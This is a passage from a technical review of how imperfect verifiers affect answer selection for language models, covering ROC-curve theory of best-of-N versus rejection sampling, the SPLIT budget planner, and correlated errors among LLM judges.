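Removing all the verifier's information lowers Llama's score by seven points and Qwen's by only 0.3. A weighted vote with random weights is close to a plain majority vote, and Qwen's majority answers are already about as good as its weighted ones. A system can therefore be robust to a damaged verifier because the verifier was contributing little in the first place.

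Tang and colleagues ran this test to check their method, which uses the scores of the first half of the traces to adjust how the generator writes the second half. The method beat the weighted vote in all 30 combinations of generator, number of traces and damage to the scores. Even with fully shuffled scores, it won by 0.1 to 1.3 points, so part of its advantage does not come from the verifier.

### Real error rates are lopsided

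Symmetric flips make false acceptances and false rejections equally common, which is rare in real checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the checkers that supply rewards for training. Programs that compare an answer with the key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected notation. Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Language models acting as judges also tend to accept too much, with exceptions such as the reward model AceMath-7B-RM.

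The next table gives the precision ceiling for three pairs of measured rates, at the GSM8K experiment's solve rate of 0.209. The last column gives the ceiling for a flipped grader whose two error rates have the same average.

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Ceiling | Ceiling with symmetric errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
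| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Like the strict verifier in the previous section, AceMath-7B-RM has a high ceiling although it rejects many correct answers. A flip experiment with the same average error rate would not show this. AceMath-7B-RM's strictness means more sampling is needed. At this solve rate, it accepts a correct trace about once in eight attempts, compared with once in five for a perfect verifier. These rates are only a rough guide to selection, because the rule-based checker needs the answer key, which a selector doesn't have, and AceMath-7B-RM was measured on artificially corrupted wrong answers.

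A real verifier's error rates also change with difficulty, while a flip rate is the same for every question. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without access to the answer key, rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. On a problem that the generator solves once in a hundred attempts, an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 0.9 give a ceiling of 8%. If the TPR drops to 0.51, as it did for that verifier on the hardest problems, the ceiling drops to 5%.

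## ROC-n-reroll and the limits of best-of-N

A grader that flips verdicts at a fixed rate has one TPR and one FPR, but a verifier that gives scores has a pair for every threshold. These pairs form its ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for a single problem, this curve and the generator's solve rate determine the accuracy of best-of-N at every N. It proved the same for *rejection sampling*, which draws one trace at a time and submits the first one whose score reaches a fixed threshold.

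Rejection sampling has no fixed N. If the generator's solve rate is $p$, a trace passes the threshold with probability $pT+(1-p)F$, where $T$ is the TPR and $F$ the FPR. The average number of traces drawn is therefore

$$C=\frac{1}{pT+(1-p)F},$$

and the accuracy is the share of passing traces that are correct, which equals $C\,pT$. A stricter threshold costs more traces.

### Two verifiers with the same AUC

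Suppose two synthetic verifiers score traces on a problem with $p=0.2$. Verifier A scores half of the correct traces above every wrong one, and its scores for the other half have the same distribution as its scores for wrong traces. Its ROC curve, plotted as (FPR, TPR), runs straight from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) and then straight to (1, 1). Verifier B scores half of the wrong traces below every correct one, and its scores for the other half have the same distribution as its scores for correct traces. Its curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and then straight to (1, 1).

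Both curves have an AUC of 0.75. Best-of-2 succeeds if both traces are correct, or if exactly one is and it outscores the other, which happens with a probability equal to the AUC. Its accuracy is

$$p^2+2p(1-p)\,\text{AUC}=0.04+0.32\times0.75=0.28$$

with either verifier. With more traces, the accuracies separate. A tenth of all traces are correct ones that A recognises, so best-of-N with A almost always succeeds once N is large, and its accuracy is $1-0.8\times0.9^{N-1}$. B can only discard the worst 40% of traces. One third of the rest are correct, and the accuracy is $(1-0.4^N)/3$.

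| Traces (average for rejection sampling) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, best-of-N | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.417 | 0.617 | 0.835 | 0.969 |
| A, rejection sampling | 0.200 | 0.289 | 0.467 | 0.822 | 1 | 1 |
| B, best-of-N | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| B, rejection sampling | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

As N grows, A tends to 1 and B to 1/3, so neither the AUC nor the best-of-2 result shows which verifier is better with many traces. Under rejection sampling, B is ahead until the average reaches 2.5 traces, so a developer who compared the verifiers at an average of two traces would choose B, which does far worse at eight.

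### From the ROC curve to best-of-N

Best-of-N fails when a wrong trace gets the highest score. Take a wrong trace that a share $F$ of wrong traces outscore. A share $T(F)$ of correct traces outscore it too, so another random trace scores below it with probability

$$\psi(F)=(1-p)(1-F)+p\,(1-T(F)).$$

It wins only if all $N-1$ other traces score below it. For a random wrong trace, $F$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and any of the N traces could be the wrong winner. Hence

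$$\text{accuracy}=1-N(1-p)\int_0^1\psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF.$$

Dorner and colleagues derive the same formula by conditioning on how many of the N traces are correct. A perfect verifier has $T(F)=1$ for every $F$, so the formula reduces to coverage, $1-(1-p)^N$. For A, $\psi(F)=0.9(1-F)$, which gives the expression above.

For large N, $\psi^{N-1}$ is close to zero except where $F$ is tiny, so only the bottom-left corner of the ROC curve matters. If $T(0)$ is above zero, some correct traces outscore every wrong one, and with enough sampling one of them will turn up. The accuracy tends to 1. Otherwise the curve near the origin resembles a straight line with slope $g$, and $\psi(F)\approx1-(1-p+pg)F$. The integral is then about $1/\big(N(1-p+pg)\big)$, and the accuracy tends to

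$$\frac{pg}{pg+1-p}.$$

B has $g=2$, so its limit is 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. Rejection sampling has the same limit, because $T/F$ approaches $g$ as the threshold rises. For yes-or-no verdicts, the slope at the origin is TPR/FPR, and the limit is the precision ceiling.

Iyengar derives the same limit from the distribution of scores. As N grows, best-of-N accuracy approaches the precision at the top of the score range, which is the share of correct traces among those with the highest score the verifier ever gives. A's top group contains only correct traces, so its precision is 1. B's contains every correct trace and half of the wrong ones, so its precision is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3.

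In the eight-trace example, the top-scoring trace is wrong. If a generator produced those eight traces with equal probability, best-of-N would be right 54% of the time at three traces, 34% at eight and 1% at 32. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy can't decline like this when the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. A curve is concave when a higher score never makes a trace less likely to be correct. The fall in accuracy that OpenAI saw beyond 400 traces in 2021 therefore suggests that its verifier had non-concave curves on at least some problems.

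### Rejection sampling at equal compute

If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling that draws N traces on average is at least as accurate as best-of-N. The proof treats best-of-N as rejection sampling with a random threshold. Best-of-N selects a trace if it scores higher than the other $N-1$, so the highest score among those others acts as the threshold. This threshold rejects a share $(N-1)/N$ of traces on average, as does the fixed threshold in rejection sampling that draws N traces on average. But the random threshold is sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. By Jensen's inequality, this variation raises the error rate when the curve is concave, because a threshold that is too lenient lets in more extra wrong traces than one that is too strict by the same amount keeps out.

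Rejection sampling can be much more accurate than best-of-N at moderate budgets. With A's strictest threshold, it draws ten traces on average and is always right, while best-of-10 is right 69% of the time.

In the August 2026 version of their paper, Dorner and colleagues restrict the abstract's claim to problems where the verifier's ROC curve is concave, a condition that the theorem required but the earlier abstract omitted. The eight traces show why the condition matters. At a threshold of 0.85, rejection sampling accepts only trace 8, which is wrong, so it draws eight traces on average and never gives the right answer. Best-of-8 is right 34% of the time. At a threshold of 0.55, three of the four accepted traces are correct, so rejection sampling is right 75% of the time and draws two traces on average. No best-of-N does as well on this problem. When the curve is not concave, the best threshold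 may be well below the highest scores, and finding it takes labelled traces.

Rejection sampling is also harder to run. A developer can generate the N traces for best-of-N in parallel and knows in advance how much compute they will take, but with rejection sampling the developer has to wait for the verdict on each trace before deciding whether to generate another. With A's strictest threshold, 12% of runs need more than 20 traces.

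The theory also applies to reinforcement learning, which usually penalizes the generator for moving away from its original version. Suppose the reward is 1 for a trace that passes the verifier's threshold and 0 otherwise. Dorner and colleagues show that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal trained generator produces the same distribution of traces as rejection sampling. If a generator were trained to this optimum on a problem, its accuracy on that problem would therefore equal the verifier's precision. Hou's good results from training on flipped verdicts are compatible with this, because those runs stopped after at most 80 steps, far from the optimum, and Hou tested the models on new questions.

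### Why small budgets don't predict large ones

Accuracy at small budgets depends mostly on the right-hand part of the ROC curve, while its limit as the budget grows depends on the left-hand end. Rejection sampling that averages at most $C$ traces only uses thresholds that accept at least one trace in $C$. For any accuracies a developer observes up to that budget (other than zero at the budget itself), Dorner and colleagues can construct two verifiers that match them, one whose accuracy tends to 0 as the budget grows further and one whose accuracy tends to 1.

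Best-of-N accuracy depends on the whole ROC curve, but the far left has little effect when N is small. Changing the curve only where the FPR is below $\delta$ changes accuracy by at most $N(1-p)\delta$. At $p=0.2$ and $\delta=0.0001$, best-of-100 accuracy changes by at most 0.8 percentage points. But if the highest-scoring 0.01% of wrong traces outscore every correct trace, accuracy falls toward 0 as N grows.

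A concave curve rules out a decline but not a late improvement. For example, if verifier B changed only by giving one in 200 correct traces a score that no wrong trace ever gets, its curve would stay concave.

| Traces | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, best-of-N | 0.280 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| B with the change, best-of-N | 0.280 | 0.337 | 0.353 | 0.754 | 1 |

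Anyone who plotted the second row up to 32 traces would probably conclude that it had levelled off. Measuring the ROC curve directly helps, but a thousand labelled traces of this problem would include only about 800 wrong ones, too few to measure it at FPRs much below 1/800. Any forecast for a much larger N therefore depends on an assumption about the part of the curve that the labels don't cover.

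In best-of-N, the winning trace usually comes from roughly the top 1/N of verifier scores. A developer comparing verifiers for use with 32 traces therefore learns more from their precision in the top 3% of scores than from their AUC. Dorner and colleagues suggest that future work could train different verifiers for different sampling budgets.

### Tests with Qwen and Llama models

Dorner and colleagues tested the formulas on individual GSM8K questions, choosing the first ones that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly. For each question, they sampled 1,000 responses from a Qwen3 or Llama generator. The same model or a different one then reasoned about each response and rated it from 0 to 10. In the main tests, each response's score was the average of five ratings.

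On one question with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, Qwen3 verifiers of different sizes gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy with up to three traces, but their accuracies diverged with more. Their ROC curves were similar at the top right and had different slopes near the origin, as the theory requires. On another question, with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, rejection sampling beat best-of-N at equal compute with both a small and a large Llama verifier. The small verifier's curve was not entirely concave, so rejection sampling can still do better when the concavity condition is mildly violated.

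The predicted accuracies closely matched the simulated ones on these questions. The same 1,000 responses supplied both the ROC curve and the pool for the simulations, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show how well a curve estimated from one set of traces would predict results on another.

ROC-n-reroll also compared rejection sampling with best-of-N on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, using Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 traces, and a question with no accepted trace by then counted as wrong. On both test sets, rejection sampling performed better at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well at small budgets, but their performance diverged as the budget grew.

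The theorems cover one problem at a time, so these dataset results are a separate finding. Rejection sampling may have an additional advantage across a dataset because it stops early on easy problems, where most traces pass, and uses more of its samples on hard ones, while best-of-N draws the same number of traces for every problem.

### How far selection may move from the generator

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, add a limit on how much a selection method may change the generator's distribution of traces. They call this limit coverage, which is a different quantity from pass@N. If the generator produces a trace $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the whole system submits it with probability $\pi(y)$, the limit requires

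$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\le\beta.$$

At $\beta=1$ the system must leave the generator's distribution unchanged. A system that submits only correct traces, and keeps their relative frequencies, makes each one $1/p$ times as likely, so it needs $\beta=5$ at $p=0.2$. In general, the highest accuracy that the limit allows is

$$p+\sqrt{p(1-p)(\beta-1)},$$

up to a maximum of 1. The difference between this accuracy and the one a method achieves is its *sub-optimality*.

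The table applies their formula for the best permitted distribution to verifiers A and B. A accepts only the correct traces it recognises, and B rejects only the wrong traces it recognises. When $\beta$ is small, the system must also submit some rejected traces to stay within the limit.

| $\beta$ | Best possible accuracy | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
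| 5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish three regimes, and all three occur with A. Up to $\beta=5$, A's sub-optimality grows because the best possible accuracy rises faster than A's. Between 5 and 10, the best possible accuracy is already at its maximum, and A's accuracy rises to match it. Beyond 10, neither accuracy changes. B's sub-optimality grows to 0.67 and stays there, so letting the system depart further from the generator doesn't make up for the wrong traces that B can't detect.

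Ordinary rejection sampling, called accept-if-correct in the paper, does not enforce the limit $\beta$. It stays within the limit only if $\beta$ is at least the average number of traces it draws, which is ten for A. The paper also proposes a sequential method that meets a tighter limit by sometimes accepting a trace the verifier rejected.

ROC-n-reroll reports that when the number of traces is fixed in advance, methods based on rejection sampling work better than best-of-N if that number is small, and worse if it is large. This is consistent with the theorem that rejection sampling outperforms best-of-N at equal compute, because the theorem concerns a version that stops as soon as a trace passes, so the number of traces it uses varies.

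### Independent traces and a fixed verifier

Both theories assume that the traces for a problem are independent draws from one distribution. The methods in Fadeeva et al. and Tang et al. break this assumption because they use verifier scores to steer generation.

Dorner and colleagues also assume that a trace's score depends on that trace alone. The Multi-Sequence Verifier and RISC score an answer partly by how many other traces agree with it, so their ROC curves change as N grows, and a curve measured at N = 8 would not be accurate at N = 64.

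Each curve belongs to one problem and one generator. If a verifier behaved like A on half the problems and like B on the other half, with $p=0.2$ on all of them, the average accuracy of best-of-N would tend to 2/3. A ROC curve pooled over many problems can't be used in the formula to get this average, because it also reflects differences in difficulty.

The limits apply to methods that select one trace by its score, and a vote can exceed them. In B's top group, a third of the traces are right and two thirds are wrong. If the wrong traces are split equally among four answers, each wrong answer has only a sixth of the group. With enough traces, a majority vote within the group would then almost always be right, while the accuracy of best-of-N with the same scores would stay at 1/3.

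## SPLIT and simulated verifiers with correlated errors

The theory of best-of-N covers one problem, one generator and one verdict per trace. A developer with a fixed budget must also decide which generators to sample, how many traces to draw, and how many times to verify each one. Iyengar built SPLIT, a planner that makes these choices from a small labelled sample, and tested it with simulated verifiers and then with real ones. The results therefore also show how well a simulation predicts the behaviour of real verifiers.

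### How the simulated verifier works

The simulation uses the 10,000 traces per problem that Brown and colleagues released for 128 MATH problems and 140 competitive programming problems from CodeContests.

The simulated verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an average FPR of 0.1. Unlike Hou's flip rate, the FPR varies by problem, and the program draws it from a skewed beta distribution. About 46% of problems have an FPR below 0.01, and about 5% have one above 0.5.

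Another setting controls what happens when the verifier judges the same trace several times. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes, because whatever misled them the first time is still in the trace. The simulation therefore gives each trace its own acceptance probability $q$, drawn from

$$q\sim\text{Beta}\big(\kappa m,\ \kappa(1-m)\big),$$

where $m$ is the TPR for a correct trace and the problem's FPR for a wrong one. The concentration $\kappa$ sets how closely $q$ clusters around $m$, and two calls on the same trace have a correlation of $1/(\kappa+1)$. When $\kappa$ is very large, the calls are independent. When it is near zero, almost every $q$ is close to 0 or 1, and further calls only repeat the first.

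The next table shows the effect on a problem with a solve rate of 0.2, where a trace passes if at least five of nine calls accept it.

| Calls per trace | Correlation between calls | TPR | FPR | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.69 |
| Nine, independent | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| Nine, $\kappa=4$ | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.86 |
| Nine, $\kappa=1$ | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.74 |

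Iyengar used $\kappa=4$, which is optimistic for a single judge. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge the same answers ten times each. On a set of 150 answers, half of them correct, the correlation between calls was 0.50 to 0.93, including under a prompt that withheld the reference answer. With correlation $\rho$, $N$ calls carry as much information as

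$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, so ten calls were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. This number can never exceed $1/\rho$, however many calls the developer pays for. Sending each call to a different judge can lower the correlation, and Iyengar's tests with real judges do this.

### From a labelled pilot to a plan

SPLIT submits a random accepted trace and counts a problem as failed if the verifier accepts none. If the solve rate is $p$, the TPR is $T$ and the FPR is $F$, a trace passes with probability $s=pT+(1-p)F$, and the system succeeds with probability

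$$\frac{pT}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big).$$

The fraction is the precision ceiling, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of N traces passes. With $p=0.2$, $T=0.9$, $F=0.1$ and four traces, the factors are 0.69 and 0.70, so the success rate is 48%.

To estimate these quantities, the developer labels a pilot, which in most tests had 32 traces per problem for a random half of the problems. SPLIT fits a beta distribution to the solve rates of all pilot problems and averages the formula over it. It fits another to the false positive rates. Using the raw solve rates instead would be misleading, because a problem with a solve rate of 2% would have no correct trace among 32 about half the time.

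The planner then predicts success for every configuration the budget allows, including single generators, pairs of generators in three proportions, and one, three, five or nine verifier calls per trace. It picks the one with the highest predicted success. Its *regret*, measured on the other half of the problems, is how many percentage points its choice falls below the best configuration in hindsight.

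The table gives average regret over budgets from 4 to 256, where a trace from Llama-3-8B uses 1 unit and traces from larger models use more in proportion to model size. The last column uses each programming problem's public tests as a real verifier and the full test suite as the ground truth.

| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, simulated verifier | CodeContests, public tests |
|---|---|---|---|
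| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| SPLIT, errors assumed independent | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| Fixed growth rates | 11.95 | 0.78 | |
| Strongest model only | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Equal mix of all models | 16.73 | 3.62 | 2.33 |
| Highest accuracy per unit of cost | 19.81 | 5.31 | 3.74 |

The fixed growth rates come from *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025), which found that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verifications. That rule was for a single generator whose verifier writes out its reasoning, so Iyengar's version tests whether it transfers to other settings.

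The 12-point losses on MATH are weak evidence about the strongest model itself. A trace from Llama-3-70B uses 8.75 units of budget, so at a budget of 4 the rule can't generate one and submits nothing, while SPLIT draws three traces from the 8-billion-parameter model and solves 36% of problems. At large budgets the strongest model is nearly optimal, and a developer would presumably use a smaller model when the budget was too low for a large one. On CodeContests the same flaw makes little difference, because hardly any configuration solves many problems at small budgets.

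The comparison with the version that assumes independent errors is more informative, because both versions use the same pilot and search the same configurations. Ignoring correlation tripled the regret on MATH and more than doubled it with real tests.

### Shared blind spots

Part of that regret comes from overrating mixtures of generators. Suppose two generators each fail completely on 40% of problems and reliably solve the rest. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 16% of problems, so a mixture could solve the other 84%. If they fail on the same problems, a mixture can solve only 60%.

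Real generators are closer to the second case. On MATH, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. If their solve rates were independent, mixing the two models should gain 5 points. The real gain is 1.6, and SPLIT predicts 2.4. SPLIT models the overlap with a *Gaussian copula*, which draws a pair of correlated normal variables for each problem and converts each variable to a solve rate that follows its generator's distribution.

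Using many more systems does not remove the blind spots. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, and found 26 bugs that none of them solved.

### Why bad forecasts can still give good plans

On MATH with the simulated verifier, SPLIT's largest prediction error across configurations averaged 11.1 points, about twenty times its regret. Let $e(c)$ be the predicted success of configuration $c$ minus its true success, $\hat c$ the planner's choice and $c^*$ the best one. The planner chose $\hat c$ because its prediction was at least as high as that for $c^*$, so

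$$\text{regret}\le e(\hat c)-e(c^*).$$

If SPLIT predicts that two configurations will solve 50% and 55% of problems and they actually solve 40% and 45%, it is ten points off on both but still picks the better one. Most of SPLIT's error was shared across configurations in this way, because one random half of the problems was easier than the other.

Iyengar also derived a bound on regret that holds with 95% probability. With so few problems, the bound is 60 to 73 points, which is too loose to show that SPLIT plans well, so the evidence for that is the measured regret.

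### Results with real verifiers

For mathematics and science questions, Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language-model judges that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had released with Weaver. Each call goes to a randomly chosen judge and uses as much of the budget as one trace. The problem is how to divide the budget between traces and calls.

| Rule | Regret, MATH-500 | Regret, GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT, each problem's own judge rates | 0.06 | 0.02 |
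| SPLIT, separate model of each judge | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| SPLIT, calls assumed independent | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Fixed growth rates | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Judging every trace once is nearly optimal on MATH-500 and costs 2.6 points on GPQA, so no fixed number of calls suits both.

On SWE-bench Verified, SPLIT chose the threshold for a verifier that scores software patches. With a single attempt, submitting the patch only if it scored above 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected good patches and no second attempt could replace them. SPLIT used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Its regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5.

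However, regret only compares a choice with the other options in the search. In this test, the planner's options did not include best-of-N, although submitting the highest-scoring of 16 patches resolved 4.4 points more issues than the best threshold did. A developer could therefore have had almost no regret and still used the worse selection method.

SPLIT also has no clear advantage in several comparisons. With real CodeContests tests, its 0.32-point lead over always using the strongest model was not significant. When Iyengar priced every model's tokens equally, always using the strongest model was optimal, and SPLIT trailed it by half a point. SPLIT forecast coverage slightly less accurately than a fitted power law, with an average error of 3.3 points against 2.6. For best-of-N on SWE-bench, the errors were 3.3 and 1.6.

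Iyengar used each problem's measured rates to simulate a variation on the plan that stops at the first accepted trace, as rejection sampling does. This variation matched the original plan's success on CodeContests while using 5% to 25% less of the budget. Using the remaining budget on unsolved problems, and updating the mix of generators along the way, raised simulated success by 0.56 points on average.

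### When more judge calls hurt

A majority of many calls turns a tendency into a near certainty. If a wrong trace fools 75% of calls, it passes a nine-call majority 95% of the time. If it fools 5%, it almost never passes. Repeated judging therefore removes the wrong traces that fool judges occasionally and makes acceptance more likely for those that fool them usually. The precision ceiling falls when the FPR grows by a larger factor than the TPR:

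$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

where the subscript is the number of calls.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong traces each pass 75% of verifier calls, and the other 40% each pass 5%. The FPR is 0.47 with one call and approaches 0.60 with many. Suppose every call accepts the same 90% of correct traces and rejects the other 10%. More calls then leave the TPR at 0.9, and at a solve rate of 0.4 the ceiling drops from 0.56 toward 0.50. If instead each correct trace passes 60% of calls, more calls raise the TPR from 0.6 toward 1, and the ceiling rises from 0.46 toward 0.53 even though more wrong traces pass.

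Both patterns occur with the eight real judges. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 0.507 to 0.534 for wrong traces (a factor of 1.052) and from 0.931 to 0.955 for correct traces (a factor of 1.026). About 78% of the traces are correct, so pooled precision fell from 86.7% to 86.4%. A third of the wrong traces are accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote can't reject them.

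The harm to accuracy is slight. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of MATH-500 problems, but the average ceiling barely moved, and the share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. Always using nine calls has a regret of 1.69 points, mainly because each extra call uses budget that would otherwise go to a trace.

On GPQA, nine calls multiplied the acceptance of wrong traces by 0.75 and that of correct traces by 1.07. The ceiling rose on 86% of problems, and its average rose from 0.569 to 0.638.

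Selection accuracy can also level off when one model judges candidates by comparing them. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's selection accuracy on programming problems stopped improving as judging compute grew, at every number of candidates tested.

### Simulated and real gains on GPQA

Iyengar used the GPQA judges to test a simulation directly, by predicting how many points nine calls would add over one call and comparing the predictions with the real gain.

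| Traces per problem | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Predicted, pooled error rates | 3.7 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| Predicted, separate model of each judge | 3.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Predicted, each problem's own rates | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Pooling the error rates across problems doubles the predicted gain at 64 traces, because judges' error rates change with difficulty. On GPQA, the rank correlation with difficulty was 0.54 for the TPR and 0.65 for the FPR.

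An example with two problems shows how this distorts a simulation. A generator solves the first problem half the time and never solves the second. The judges accept 90% of correct traces. They also accept 60% of wrong traces on the first, easier problem and 30% on the second. With nine independent calls, the FPR rises to 0.73 on the first problem and falls to 0.10 on the second. The ceiling therefore drops from 0.60 to 0.58 on the first problem and stays at zero on the second.

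The pooled FPR falls from 0.40 to 0.31 because most wrong traces come from the unsolvable problem. A simulation that applies the pooled rates to both problems predicts that the ceiling on the solvable problem will rise from 0.69 to 0.76, even though the FPR improved only on the unsolvable problem, which has no correct traces.

The prediction of 4.6 points needs more data than the others. Iyengar averaged the formula over the pilot problems' own traces, using the share of the eight judges that accepted each trace, so a developer would need to label those traces and run every judge on them.

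The extra accuracy changes the plan only in some cases. The separate model of each judge overstated the GPQA gain by a factor of two, yet its regret was only 0.05 points. On SWE-bench, pooling led the planner to choose too strict a threshold for 16 attempts, and regret rose from 0.33 to 2.36 points.

SPLIT's forecasting advantage over a power law was also larger in simulation. When both used a pilot of 32 traces to predict success with up to 8,192, SPLIT was off by 1.9 points with the simulated verifier and the power law by 7.6. With real CodeContests tests, the errors were 2.1 and 2.8. The public tests have an FPR of zero on most problems, whereas the simulated FPR is never zero. At 8,192 traces, even an FPR of 0.001 lets through about eight wrong traces, so success levels off in simulation but might keep growing with real tests.

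### Building a population of synthetic verifiers

A developer who wants to compare selection methods under many verifiers should start from labelled traces and let the simulated verifier's error rates vary with each problem's solve rate. With plenty of labelled traces, the simulation can use each problem's measured rates. With fewer, it can sample the solve rate, TPR and FPR jointly from a three-way Gaussian copula, as SPLIT does for software patches.

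The TPR and FPR also have to form a realistic pair. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how to divide attempts among problems and varied a simulated verifier's error rates one at a time. Bae compared a method that favours problems a related model has often solved with giving every unsolved problem an equal turn. On MATH with Pythia-1.4B and an average of 16 attempts per problem, the method solved 11.1 points more than equal turns with a perfect verifier. The gain fell to 6.7 points at an FPR of 2% and 0.6 at 5%, because false acceptances stopped most of the unsolvable problems from receiving further attempts. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did no harm.

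In the simulations with false acceptances, the verifier still accepted every correct trace. By contrast, the real reward models that Bae tested on hard MATH-500 and GPQA problems accepted only 2% to 15% of correct traces when thresholds were set for an FPR of about 1%. On MATH-500, the best of them kept 44% to 67% of the gain available with a perfect verifier. Choosing each pair of true and false positive rates from a measured ROC curve would keep impossible verifiers out of the simulated population.

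Even when simulated error rates vary with difficulty, treating judges' votes as independent can overstate the accuracy of the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then simulated independent votes, using each judge's measured error rates at three levels of difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, while the real majority was right 72% of the time. Differences in difficulty explained 7% of the gap with three levels and 13.5% with ten.

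The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for repeated calls, nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, because pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The labels in this test are majority opinions of 100 annotators, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

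A simulation can produce correlated errors by giving each trace one component of $q$ that all judges share and another that is specific to each judge. A single correlation may understate how much the judges' errors overlap in the cases where overlap is most harmful. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one judge had been most confidently wrong. Language-model judges repeated its answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with 50% expected from their usual error rates. Human raters had disagreed about many of these cases, which may explain some of the repetition. If verifiers share their most confident errors, averaging their scores will not remove the wrong traces that best-of-N tends to pick.

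Verifier errors are also likely to be correlated across traces with the same wrong answer, which SPLIT's formula leaves out. In the eight-trace example, a majority vote over the accepted traces returned 42, the right answer, 98% of the time when each verdict had an independent 10% chance of being flipped. If each flip instead applies to all traces with the same answer, the vote returns 42 only when the verifier rejects 36 and accepts 42, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, even though the TPR and FPR are the same in both cases.

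Estimating a population's error rates also requires labels. Zhang and Martinez fitted a model to repeated verdicts without using labels. The model assumed that calls were independent, and it underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 settings. Judges that repeat a mistake are consistent, and under this model consistency counts as evidence of accuracy. Allowing for correlation removed much of the bias, but for simulated judges with a true total error rate of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate was still about 0.19 too low.

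Before using the simulated verifiers, the developer should compare their verdicts with real ones on held-out problems. Matching the average TPR and FPR is too weak a test, since Kohli's simulation matched each judge's error rates and still missed by 22 points. A better test is to count the cases that every judge gets wrong. Kohli found 51 in 1,000, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The developer can also include some real verifiers in the experiment, as Yoshiyama and colleagues did by running LiveCodeBench's public and private tests alongside their constructed ones. If a selection method outperforms the alternatives with the simulated verifiers but does worse than them with the real ones, the simulation has probably left out a kind of error that affects selection.
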